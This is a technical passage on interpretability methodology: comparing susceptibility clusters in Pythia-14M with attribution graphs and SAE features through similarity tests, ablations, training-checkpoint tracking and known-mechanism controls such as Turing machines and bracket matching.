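The starting point in step 2 differs from the usual one. An attribution graph normally starts from several of the likeliest next tokens, weighted by probability, so a graph for "Let p" could partly explain some other continuation. Friedman and Song start from a single chosen logit instead. They rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and then define a node's influence as the total weight of all paths from it to the logit. If *N* is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the logit's row of

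$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots$$

where the first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. Suppose one feature supplies 60% of the input to the logit, and a second feature supplies half of the first one's input. The second feature's influence along that path is 0.3.

Susceptibility concerns the loss, which depends on the logits of competing tokens as well as the token's own logit. A feature that raises every logit equally, for example, has no effect on the loss. A graph that starts from the token's logit alone therefore doesn't quite match susceptibility. Starting the graph from the token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all logits corrects for this, because for small changes that difference changes at the same rate as the log probability.

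Some graphs will be for tokens to which the model assigned a low probability, because Gordon and colleagues sampled tokens regardless of loss. The two older studies kept only confident predictions. A study should report results separately for likely and unlikely tokens, since a graph for a token with a probability of 1% traces an output that the model would rarely produce.

#### Three small graphs

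The following example uses three parentheses and invented influences. Graph A explains the parenthesis after "Let p", and graph B explains the one after "Calculate w(2) + w". Both parentheses belong to a cluster for function calls. Graph C explains the parenthesis after "Which is nearest to 2?", which belongs to a cluster for multiple-choice options. Where a feature appears at two positions, the table shows the sum of its influences.

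| Feature | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" at the start of a problem | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter used as a function name | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 |
| An opening parenthesis comes next | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Multiple-choice question | 0 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

The cosine similarity of two graphs is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For A and B, it is

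$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2}\;\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.90.$$

The similarity is 0.38 for A and C, and 0.42 for B and C. The average similarity is therefore 0.90 within the function-call cluster and 0.40 between clusters, a gap of 0.50. All three graphs share the feature for an upcoming parenthesis, so graphs from different clusters are still somewhat similar. They differ in the evidence that led the model to expect a parenthesis.

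#### Shuffling among occurrences of one token

A gap could arise by chance, so the next step is to shuffle the cluster labels and recompute the gap. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the clusters and the graphs agree more than expected by chance. The shuffle must move labels between tokens, not between pairs, because each graph appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

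In the example, there are only three ways to choose the odd one out. If A and C shared a cluster, the gap would be −0.28, and if B and C did, it would be −0.22. The real gap is the largest of the three, but this would happen by chance one time in three. With ten graphs in each of two clusters, there are 92,378 ways to divide them, so the test can provide much stronger evidence.

As in the shuffled-membership test for SAE features, the labels should be shuffled only among occurrences of the same token. Other suitable tokens include the full stop and "00". The full stop has a cluster for decimal points (C127) and one for the ends of mathematical statements (C198), while "00" has a cluster for the minutes in a time (C389) and one for bytes in hexadecimal code (C65).

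The five parenthesis clusters also allow a finer test. If graphs from C81, C95 and C349 are indistinguishable but differ from those of C241 and C316, the graphs support the distinction between the two roles but not the division of function calls into three clusters. That division may come from the search procedure or from a difference that the graphs leave out.

Clusters with several different tokens require another version of the test. If C63, the cluster of modal verbs after a subject, reflects a shared role, a graph for "must" in C63 should resemble a graph for "will" in C63 more than it resembles a graph for "will" in C411, which contains only that word. Each comparison pairs one "must" with one "will", so features that promote only one of the two words lower both similarities. The shuffle reassigns the labels C63 and C411 among the occurrences of "will".

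Even a clear gap could come from similarities in the surrounding text. Two algebra problems have many words in common, and their graphs will share features for those words whether or not the features explain the cluster. To control for this, one can shuffle only within one subset of the Pile, as before, and also recompute the gap using only pairs of contexts with few words in common.

### Pooling the graphs of a cluster

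Once individual graphs have passed the test, a single summary for each cluster would make them easier to read. The plain average is a poor summary because it can't distinguish a feature that contributes to every graph from one that contributes strongly to a few. Friedman and Song provide an alternative, which they designed for several phrasings of the same fact. They divide a feature's score in each graph by that graph's median score to get Φ, then combine the *m* graphs with a power mean:

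$$P_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The comparison uses ρ = ½, which gives more weight to features that recur in many graphs, and ρ = 2, which gives more weight to features that are strong in any of them. The three features below have the same plain average.

| Scores in four graphs | Plain average | ρ = ½ | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
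| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

A large difference between the last two columns means that only some of the tokens use that feature. If a cluster has many such features, and they fall into two sets that rarely occur in the same graph, the cluster is probably a mixture like the one for "to". C11 would be a good cluster to examine because it contains 7,071 tokens and at least four different prepositions.

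Friedman and Song released this pooling method without evaluating it. Their experiments concern the main part of Circuit-Diff, which edits one fact in Gemma-2-2B and looks for features that appear in or disappear from the graph. For 24 facts, they tested these features by amplifying or suppressing the top 5% in the unedited model. Amplifying the features that had appeared raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. For suppressing the old answer, influence alone did about as well, and it did better when they removed features that had changed only slightly. Influence is therefore a reasonable weight for the feature vectors, but these experiments don't test whether the power mean finds what a group of graphs has in common.

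#### Grouping features that do the same job

Two graphs can also look different because a transcoder has split one pattern into several features. If graph A contains a feature for function names and graph B contains a narrower one, the graphs' cosine similarity falls even though the two features play the same role. Grouping such features and giving each group one entry in the vector would reduce this effect.

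ADAG groups the features of attribution graphs automatically, using two lists for each feature in each context. One contains the input attribution, which measures how much each earlier token contributed to the feature's activation. The other contains the output contribution, which measures how much the feature raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token. Arora and colleagues compute the similarity *a* of two features' input lists and the similarity *b* of their output lists, set negative values to zero, and combine them with the harmonic mean:

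$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If two features respond to the same text but promote different tokens, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* might be 0.1. The plain average of *a* and *b* is 0.5, but *s* is only 0.18, so the features are not grouped together. ADAG averages *s* over the contexts in which both features survive pruning, then applies spectral clustering.

Arora and colleagues tested the grouping on questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 64 groups of neurons. They measured how well each neuron fits its own group compared with other groups, where 1 is a perfect score. ADAG scored 0.19 and an ordinary clustering method scored 0.02. A variant of ADAG scored 0.27, but its groups were much more uneven in size. The measure somewhat favours ADAG because it uses the same input and output lists as the grouping.

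Interventions give more independent evidence. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, setting one group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. In a second experiment, a prompt led the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Zeroing a group linked to safety warnings raised that rate to 88%, though 21% of the answers became incoherent.

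These groups clearly affect the model's output, but ADAG groups features, not prompts, and both datasets contain variations on one kind of question. ADAG also gives two features a similarity of zero if they never survive pruning in the same context. When a feature splits cleanly, the resulting features may never fire on the same kind of text, so ADAG would separate features that should be grouped together for this comparison. A better method would average each feature's output contributions over all its own contexts, using a fixed list of next tokens, and compare the averages. The researcher should form the groups without looking at the susceptibility clusters, or the two would agree partly because of how the groups were chosen.

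### What the graphs leave out

#### Attention patterns

Attribution graphs explain attention less than any other part of the model, yet attention heads probably account for 24 of the 32 entries in a Pythia-14M susceptibility vector. A susceptibility includes the effect of changing the weights that determine where a head attends, but a standard graph holds the attention patterns fixed. The neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues have the same limitation.

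The names in HTML closing tags (C217) show how this could hide a shared mechanism. To predict "span" in a closing tag, the model has to find the matching opening tag and copy its name. It might use the same heads to do the same thing for "div". The first graph would contain features for "span" and the second features for "div", so their similarity could be low. Neither graph includes the heads' search for the opening tag, which both predictions share.

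Dissimilar graphs are weak evidence against a shared mechanism in clusters of this kind. Both older studies left out simple cases of copying, so they offer little guidance.

One partial remedy is to record which heads carry each edge. With attention patterns fixed, an edge's weight is a sum over the routes between its two nodes, and each route passes through particular heads or none. Adding up the influence that passes through each head gives 24 numbers for every token, which can be compared with the token's 24 susceptibilities for the same heads. In the HTML example, both tokens should have high values for the heads that copy the tag name. This would show that the heads moved information, but not why they attended to the opening tag.

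Comparing the tokens' sparse feature circuits is another check. These circuits include features for the output of each attention layer, and Marks and colleagues estimate effects in a way that allows later attention patterns to change. If two tokens have similar sparse feature circuits but dissimilar attribution graphs, a likely reason is that attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

#### Error nodes and pruning

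Error nodes also make graphs harder to compare. Shi and colleagues explain that a graph has one at every position and layer. Two error nodes in the same layer may represent completely different computations, so counting "error" as a shared feature would overstate how similar the graphs are. Leaving the errors out avoids this, but then the comparison covers only part of the prediction.

An attribution graph can be exact even when features account for only a small part of it and error nodes account for the rest. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Friedman and Song tracked the replacement score, which measures how much of the input tokens' influence on the answer runs through features rather than error nodes. Editing a single fact in the model lowered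 this score by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, although the edited model still answered fluently and a more lenient score fell by only 0.06.

Pruning causes a different kind of distortion. The table shows how different treatments affect the three graphs above. The last row assumes that error nodes have a total influence of 0.2 each in A and B, and 0.3 in C.

| Treatment | A and B (same cluster) | A and C | B and C |
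|---|---|---|---|
| Merge positions, no pruning | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Merge positions, then remove features below 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Remove nodes below 0.25, then merge positions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Merge positions and count all errors as one feature | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Pruning before merging reverses the result. The function-name feature in graph B appears at two positions with an influence of 0.2 at each, so pruning removes both nodes. It removes the multiple-choice feature from graph C in the same way. Only the feature for an upcoming parenthesis remains in each graph, so the two graphs become identical even though they come from different clusters.

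Researchers should therefore merge first, prune lightly or not at all, and use the same rule for every graph. Marks and colleagues used minimum effects ranging from 0.1 to 0.4 for the circuits they drew in full. Varying the minimum is reasonable for making diagrams readable, but it would make a comparison of overlap misleading.

The simplest safeguard against error nodes is to report their share of the influence for each cluster and repeat the test on graphs where that share is low. If the gap between clusters grows as the error share falls, the missing computation probably obscured agreement between the clusters and the graphs. But if low-error graphs come mostly from a few clusters of simple patterns, the result will provide little evidence about the other clusters.

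Cross-layer transcoders may also learn circuits the model doesn't use. Friedman and Song cite work that found this in small artificial models with known mechanisms. Repeating the test with one transcoder per layer, or with neurons, would guard against this.

### A coarser comparison of distances

A simpler test is to check, without using the clusters, whether tokens that are close together under one method are also close under the other. It can include tokens that belong to no cluster, and it doesn't depend on where the cluster boundaries are.

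For each pair of tokens *i* and *j*, compute the distance between their susceptibility vectors, prepared in the same way as for clustering. Then compute a second distance from their graphs, using only the features in layer *l*. The agreement for that layer is the rank correlation of the two lists of distances:

$$r_l = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\; d^{\,\chi}_{ij},\ \mathrm{rank}\; d^{\,l}_{ij}\big).$$

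If the distance between two graphs is 1 minus their cosine similarity, the three graphs above have distances of 0.10 for A and B, 0.62 for A and C, and 0.58 for B and C. Suppose the susceptibility distances for the same pairs are 0.8, 2.1 and 2.4. A and B are the closest pair under both measures, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.5.

A real test might use 2,000 tokens, which form almost two million pairs. Ordinary significance formulas would treat the pairs as independent and make even a tiny correlation look conclusive. The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling the tokens in one set of distances and recomputing the correlation. As before, the shuffle should only swap occurrences of the same token. The correlation should also use only pairs that share a token, since both methods will place most parentheses far from most occurrences of "and".

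Splitting the susceptibility vector by layer allows a more detailed comparison. Each layer of Pythia-14M has four heads and one MLP block, so each token has five susceptibilities per layer. Comparing every layer of susceptibilities with every layer of graph features gives a table of 36 correlations. If both methods locate the same computation in the same layer, the highest correlations should lie along the diagonal. However, the diagonal may well be blurred, because distances based on five numbers are noisy and features in neighbouring layers often resemble each other.

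One can also compute the susceptibility distances separately from the 24 heads and from the six MLP blocks. If the graphs agree with the MLP distances but not the head distances, fixed attention probably explains much of the disagreement. The comparison should account for there being more heads than MLP blocks, for instance by drawing random sets of six heads.

Noise in either method limits the correlation between susceptibility distances and graph distances. If two independent sampling runs give susceptibility distances that correlate at 0.6, and two transcoders with different seeds give graph distances that correlate at 0.8, even perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of only about √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then correspond to roughly 0.43 without the noise. This correction assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, and it is only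 approximate for rank correlations.

Unlike the test on clusters, this one can't identify which groups of tokens the two methods agree on. A moderate correlation could mean that they agree loosely on all the tokens, or that they agree closely on a few patterns and not at all on the rest. But the test requires no pooling or choice of clusters, so it is a sensible first experiment once transcoders for Pythia-14M exist.

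## Which experiments would show that a matched pair shares a mechanism?

A cluster and a feature share a mechanism if the model relies on the feature to predict the cluster's tokens and if the susceptibilities respond to that same reliance. Overlap can't establish this, because a feature can fire on the right tokens without helping to predict them. Stronger evidence could come from removing the feature, following the cluster and the feature through training, or repeating the comparison in a model whose mechanism is known. No published study appears to have done any of this for a susceptibility cluster and its matching feature, but related experiments suggest how to design the tests and where they could mislead.

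### Removing the feature

The test has to remove the feature at the position where the model predicts the parenthesis, which in "Let p(b)" is the position of "p". Removing L3-834 at the parenthesis itself, where Gordon and colleagues measured it, can't affect the prediction of that parenthesis. If the feature fires on earlier parentheses in the same problem, it could also contribute to the prediction through attention, so a second run should remove it at every position before the target. If the feature is inactive at all of these positions, it plays no part in the prediction and the pair fails the test.

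To remove feature *k* from an activation vector *a*, subtract its contribution:

$$a' = a - z_k\, d_k,$$

where *z* is the feature's activation and *d* is its decoder direction. The other features and the SAE's error stay as they were. The next step is to compare the rise in loss on the cluster's tokens with the rise on the same tokens outside the cluster. The table gives some possible results, with invented numbers.

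| Rise in loss in the cluster | Rise on the same tokens elsewhere | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | The feature helps to predict the token in the cluster's contexts |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | The feature helps to predict the token in any context |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | The feature matters little, or other parts of the model compensate |
| −0.30 | 0.00 | The feature works against the token in the cluster's contexts |

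The second result would count against a mechanism specific to the cluster, however well the feature and the cluster overlap.

The two groups of tokens should start with similar probabilities. If removing a feature lowers a token's logit by 1, the loss rises by 0.16 for a token with a probability of 90%, but by 0.93 for a token with a probability of 10%. A cluster of hard-to-predict tokens could therefore seem to depend more on the feature even when the effect on the logit is the same. The outside group should also include tokens on which the feature is about as active as it is in the cluster. Otherwise, the loss might rise more in the cluster only because the feature fires there more often, which the overlap has already shown.

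Removing part of an activation vector can also do general damage, so the test needs a control. In a study of bracket matching in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found a 24-dimensional subspace of the activations that represents the stack of open brackets. Removing it from the components that write to it lowered the model's accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. For a matched feature, the equivalent control is to remove other features that are about as active on the same tokens.

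#### Linking the feature to the susceptibilities

A rise in loss would show that the model uses the feature, but not that the susceptibilities respond to it. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the effect of removing a head, so one measurement can't replace the other.

A more direct test holds the feature constant while the weights vary. In each altered copy of the network, set feature *k* back to the activation it had in the unaltered network, and record the token's loss as ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾. Then recompute the susceptibility:

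$$\chi^{C,(k)}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell^{(k)}_{xy} - L\big).$$

If changes to component *C* affect the token mainly through the feature, holding the feature constant should remove much of the difference between the cluster's susceptibilities and those of the same token elsewhere. If the difference remains, or holding random features constant removes just as much of it, the susceptibilities probably reflect something other than the feature.

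This experiment builds on a method of Ji and colleagues, who project the change in a component's output onto a subspace to find which variable carries the effect of a weight change. Running it on all 32 components would take a lot of compute, because each needs its own set of sampled weights. A researcher could start with the two or three components whose susceptibilities best separate the cluster from other occurrences of its token.

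### Backup components

If removing a feature has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the feature is unimportant, because other parts of the model may compensate. Baker and colleagues recount several studies of this "self-repair", in which later layers counteract the removal of an earlier component. Some of those studies found it in Pythia models. One of them, by Rushing and Nanda (2024), also suggests that "repair" may be the wrong description, since removing a component puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

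Suppose either of two features is enough to predict a token. Removing either one alone might raise the loss by 0.05, while removing both might raise it by 1.10. The single removals add up to only 0.10, so testing the features separately would miss most of their contribution. Ji and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, where removing all eight did far more damage than the eight separate removals combined.

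There are several ways to look for a hidden effect:

- Remove the matched feature together with others that are active on the same tokens.
- Hold all later components at their original outputs, so that they can't compensate. This measures only the feature's direct effect on the prediction.
- Remove every active feature at the prediction position, then restore the matched one alone. If much of the lost performance returns, the feature can support the prediction even though the model doesn't strictly need it.

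If a feature has little effect in all three experiments, and control features have a similar effect, it is unlikely to be part of the mechanism.

Susceptibilities may fail to detect redundancy in the same way. Ji and colleagues measured each component's Fisher trace, which indicates how much the model's predictions change when the component's weights move slightly in a random direction. During training, changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate removal effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. The observable in a susceptibility also varies one component at a time, so a cluster and a feature could both depend on a redundant group of heads even if no single head responds strongly.

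### Following the pair through training

If a cluster and a feature share a mechanism, they should develop at related times. The Pythia models have public checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. At each checkpoint, a researcher could measure how clearly the susceptibilities separate the cluster's tokens from other occurrences of the same token, and how much removing the feature raises the model's loss on the cluster's tokens.

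The second measurement is better than checking whether the feature exists, because information can be present long before the model uses it. Ji and colleagues found that a linear readout from Pythia-1B explained 86% of the variance in bracket nesting depth before any training. For the distance to the last open bracket, a linear readout explained only 3% of the variance before training and 68% after.

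#### The induction circuit's timing

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, suggests how closely two measurements should agree. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues tracked the average susceptibility of induction patterns in a 3-million-parameter model. This average stayed small until about step 2,000, grew slowly for several thousand steps, and then grew rapidly, starting before step 10,000.

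Earlier studies had tracked the same circuit with two other measures. K-composition measures how strongly the induction heads build on the output of heads that attend to the previous token. It rose gradually from about step 2,000, and its slope changed near step 8,500. The prefix score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It changed mostly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500. Over roughly the same period, the share of variance among induction tokens explained by the direction associated with the circuit rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

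All three measures describe one circuit, but most of the change in the prefix score came thousands of steps after the other two began to rise. A short delay between a cluster and its feature is therefore not strong evidence against a shared mechanism. The evidence would be much stronger if the cluster were fully formed long before removing the feature had any effect.

#### Tracking SAE features

There is less evidence about when SAE features emerge during training. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on the final version of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. They used exam questions as input and looked at features for academic subjects. Fewer than 3% of these concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. But the share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by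 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps.

Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation of the model's features. If the model represents a concept along a different direction early in training, an SAE from the end of training will miss it, which is a weakness of using one SAE for every checkpoint. Their SAE also had only 512 features and allowed just one to be active at a time, so a feature could become inactive because another became slightly stronger.

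A fairer test would be to train a new SAE at each checkpoint and measure how well its best-matching feature fits the cluster. The test shouldn't rely on following one feature across checkpoints, because SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

#### A trend that everything shares

Many measurements change together during training, whether or not they share a mechanism. For example, Ji and colleagues compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component, for all 144 components of Pythia-1B. They adjusted for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of components.

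Then they replaced each component's own removal effect with the median for all components, and the correlation barely changed, at 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. For 82% of components, the Fisher trace correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than with most of these substitutes, so it did carry some information specific to the component. But most of the apparent agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model.

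The gain Fisher, which measures how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller, was much more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with the component's own removal effect and at 0.12 with the median effect. The high correlation is partly expected, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero.

A timing test for clusters and features needs mismatched pairs as a control. The test would compare each cluster's development with that of its matching feature, then with that of features that match other clusters of similar frequency. If the mismatched pairs agree just as well, the timing is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

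#### Retraining without the cluster's tokens

Retraining gives stronger evidence than watching two curves rise together. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet changed the training weight of the tokens that susceptibilities linked most strongly to the induction circuit. They trained four models at each of four weightings. When these tokens had no weight, induction heads barely formed, and the susceptibilities for induction patterns were about a tenth of their usual size. With double or quadruple weight, the heads formed sooner. Models with the usual weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weight often had three.

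To test a matched pair, the researcher would retrain Pythia-14M with no weight on the cluster's tokens, then check whether removing a feature like the matched one still affects those tokens. The control would instead remove the weight from an equal number of occurrences of the same tokens outside the cluster. If the feature developed normally when the cluster had no weight, and the model still used it in the same way for other tokens, the feature would not depend on the cluster.

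Retraining is practical in larger models too. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses to prompts. They traced an unwanted side effect to a small class of training examples and confirmed the explanation with an ablation.

### Testing the method on known mechanisms

When an intervention has no detectable effect, the pair may not share a mechanism, or the test may be too weak to reveal a shared one. Running the whole comparison on a model with a known mechanism helps distinguish these possibilities.

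The induction circuit is the best positive control available, because the second principal component of the susceptibilities already separates its heads from the rest in Baker and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model. The circuit consists of two heads that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token and two induction heads. On the data side, the same component contrasted induction patterns with word endings. Evidence for bracket matching was weaker, because the third component gave positive weights to five heads, but earlier ablations had linked only three of them to closing brackets.

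The next step would be to train SAEs on this model and search for features that match a group of induction tokens. Induction can repeat any token, so a feature for "cat comes next" would cover little of the group. The search should therefore allow a match to several features together and examine the prediction position. If no features matched, or if removing the matching features had no special effect on repeated sequences, a failure on C95 would mean little.

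#### Two algorithms with the same answers

The comparison also needs a case in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. *Patterning* describes transformers that classify strings of parentheses and can learn either of two algorithms. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with equally many opening and closing parentheses. The training data exclude every string on which the two algorithms disagree, so both classify all the training examples correctly. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which algorithm it has learned.

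Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that affected the two algorithms differently, then designed two sets of extra training data based on those strings. One set worked as planned. It raised the complexity of Nested, as measured by the local learning coefficient, and all 100 retrained models learned Equal-Count.

The other set was meant to raise the complexity of Equal-Count, but it lowered the complexity of both algorithms, and Nested's fell more. Retraining still shifted models towards Nested, and average accuracy on the excluded strings rose from 31% to 50%, so the prediction about behaviour was right even though the explanation behind it was wrong. A retraining experiment on a cluster could also succeed for the wrong reason, so researchers should measure the susceptibilities and the feature again after retraining instead of relying on the change in loss.

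These models would make a good negative control for SAE features. An overlap score calculated on the training strings might be the same for both algorithms, but a valid test of shared mechanism should distinguish them.

### Turing machines

Even a well-studied circuit in a language model is only partly understood. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* by studying programs whose every step is known. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol read, a rule gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.

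Rules are discrete, so they have no nearby settings to sample. The researchers therefore replaced each rule with a probability distribution, as if the machine sometimes misread its own table. This creates a loss landscape around every correct machine and makes each rule a component with its own susceptibilities.

Their experiments used simple machines that only read and always move right. Each machine could use two intermediate states. It received a string of one to three symbols, either all letters (A and B) or all digits (0 and 1), and had to accept strings containing an A or a 0. Of about 30.5 billion possible rule tables, 18,980,499 gave the right answer for all 28 test strings. After machines that differed only in unused rules were counted as one, 38,019 remained.

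#### What unused rules look like

In some machines, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same intermediate states. Snikkers and colleagues prove that this separation constrains the susceptibilities. The table of susceptibilities with a row for each accepted string and a column for each rule on the "reject" side has rank at most 2, so every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns. The same limit holds for the table of rejected strings and rules on the "accept" side.

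The reason also applies to language models. If changes to component *C* never affect a token's loss, that loss stays at its trained value ℓ\* in every draw where only *C* moves. The susceptibility then reduces to

$$\chi^C_{xy} = \langle\phi_C\rangle\,\big(\langle \ell_{xy}\rangle - \ell^*_{xy}\big) + k_C,$$

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of the observable, ⟨ℓ⟩ is the token's average loss when all the weights move, and *k* is the same for every token. Only two patterns over tokens appear here: how fragile each token's prediction is in general, and a constant. A component that plays no part in a prediction can therefore have a susceptibility well away from zero. Its lack of involvement shows up only in the pattern across several tokens and components.

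This suggests another test for language models. If removal experiments indicate that a cluster's tokens don't use a certain set of heads, the corresponding table of raw susceptibilities should be close to rank 2. A strong third pattern would mean that the heads affect those tokens after all. (The processed vectors used for clustering could contain one extra pattern, because the processing subtracts each token's own mean.)

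In the experiments, the rank test identified all 38,019 machines correctly. Every machine that kept the two kinds of string apart was within the limit, as the theorem requires. All the others exceeded it, but this was only observed in these machines, not proved in general.

#### Symmetries and clusters

A second theorem applies to machines whose rules stay the same after swapping A with 0 and B with 1, and perhaps also swapping the two intermediate states. If the input distribution and the sampling respect this symmetry, the susceptibilities also stay the same when the corresponding strings and rules trade places. Snikkers and colleagues measured how far the estimates for five example machines departed from this, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.005 to 0.040 where a machine had the symmetry and 0.19 to 0.30 where it didn't.

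They also looked at clusters of machines rather than inputs. The clusters corresponded to particular rules, such as whether a machine stays in its initial state when it reads a B. Some clusters appeared only when the loss influenced the sampling much more strongly. They found the matching rules by trial and error, so this is weaker evidence than the theorems.

These results show that susceptibilities can reveal how a program works, even among programs that give identical answers. They don't validate the clusters in Pythia-14M. Each component in the experiments was a single rule, while an attention head contains thousands of weights and may do several jobs at once. The theorems also derive susceptibilities from a known mechanism, whereas interpreting a cluster requires inferring the mechanism from the susceptibilities.

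### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues come closest to a known-structure test in an ordinary pretrained model. They identified the bracket-matching circuit through interventions alone before comparing it with the geometry of the loss. The circuit's 26 components work in five stages: they encode each bracket, update a record of the open ones, look up the type that needs closing, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction.

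Pythia-1B predicted the correct closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors came from predicting another opening bracket. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The correlation between local learning coefficients and removal effects fell from 0.64 on artificial strings to 0.16 on natural text. The researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text, where the model may predict brackets from other cues, such as common phrases or programming syntax. The weaker correlation might therefore reflect a different mechanism rather than a failure of the geometry. Either way, the 0.16 figure is more relevant to susceptibility clusters because they come from natural text.

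They also tested whether geometry could detect interactions between pairs of components. A measure of how one component changes the network's response to another correlated only weakly with the extra effect of removing both. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

#### What this implies for susceptibilities

Ji and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities, so their results can't show that the clusters are wrong. A local learning coefficient concerns only the average loss, while a susceptibility compares one token with that average, so differences between tokens could be reliable even when the average is not. Gordon and colleagues also subtract each token's mean across components, which should remove part of any trend the components share.

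But both quantities depend on the same kind of sampling, which in one set of runs on Pythia-1B moved the weights a median of 4.76 times their typical size from where they started. When the sampler moved all the weights of the final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. It would have risen to 11.59 without any influence from the loss, so the sampler did little more than add noise. Keeping the weights close enough to their starting point required a pull about 7,000 times stronger than the standard setting of a widely used software library.

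If the pull that Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M (γ = 300) were the only limit on the draws, each weight would eventually vary by about 1/√300, or 0.058. In Pythia-1B, a spread of 0.05 to 0.06 was typically 2.6 times the size of the weights. Smaller models usually have larger individual weights, so the ratio may be lower for Pythia-14M, but it could easily be large enough to change the predictions.

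Large displacements also change what the sampler measures. Near the trained weights, the loss rises almost exactly as its curvature predicts, but further out it departs from that prediction. Ji and colleagues found that the wide-ranging sampler's results correlated with this departure (0.50) and not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). The departure followed a trend that the components shared and did not indicate their roles in the circuit.

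The remedy is to check the draws directly. To keep the predictions nearly the same, Ji and colleagues accepted altered weights only if the loss changed by at most 0.1, the accuracy by at most two percentage points, and each group of weights by at most half its typical size. The same limits would work for Pythia-14M, and the clustering could then run on the accepted draws.

This would probably remove the contrast between the usual draws and Gaussian noise, because the loss barely influences such small movements when *nβ* is only 3. The susceptibilities would also depend almost entirely on curvature. Some clusters might disappear for that reason alone, since Snikkers and colleagues give an example of structure that susceptibilities detect but curvature misses. The clusters that survived would be the best candidates for the feature-removal test, because they would describe the model while it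 still makes its normal predictions.
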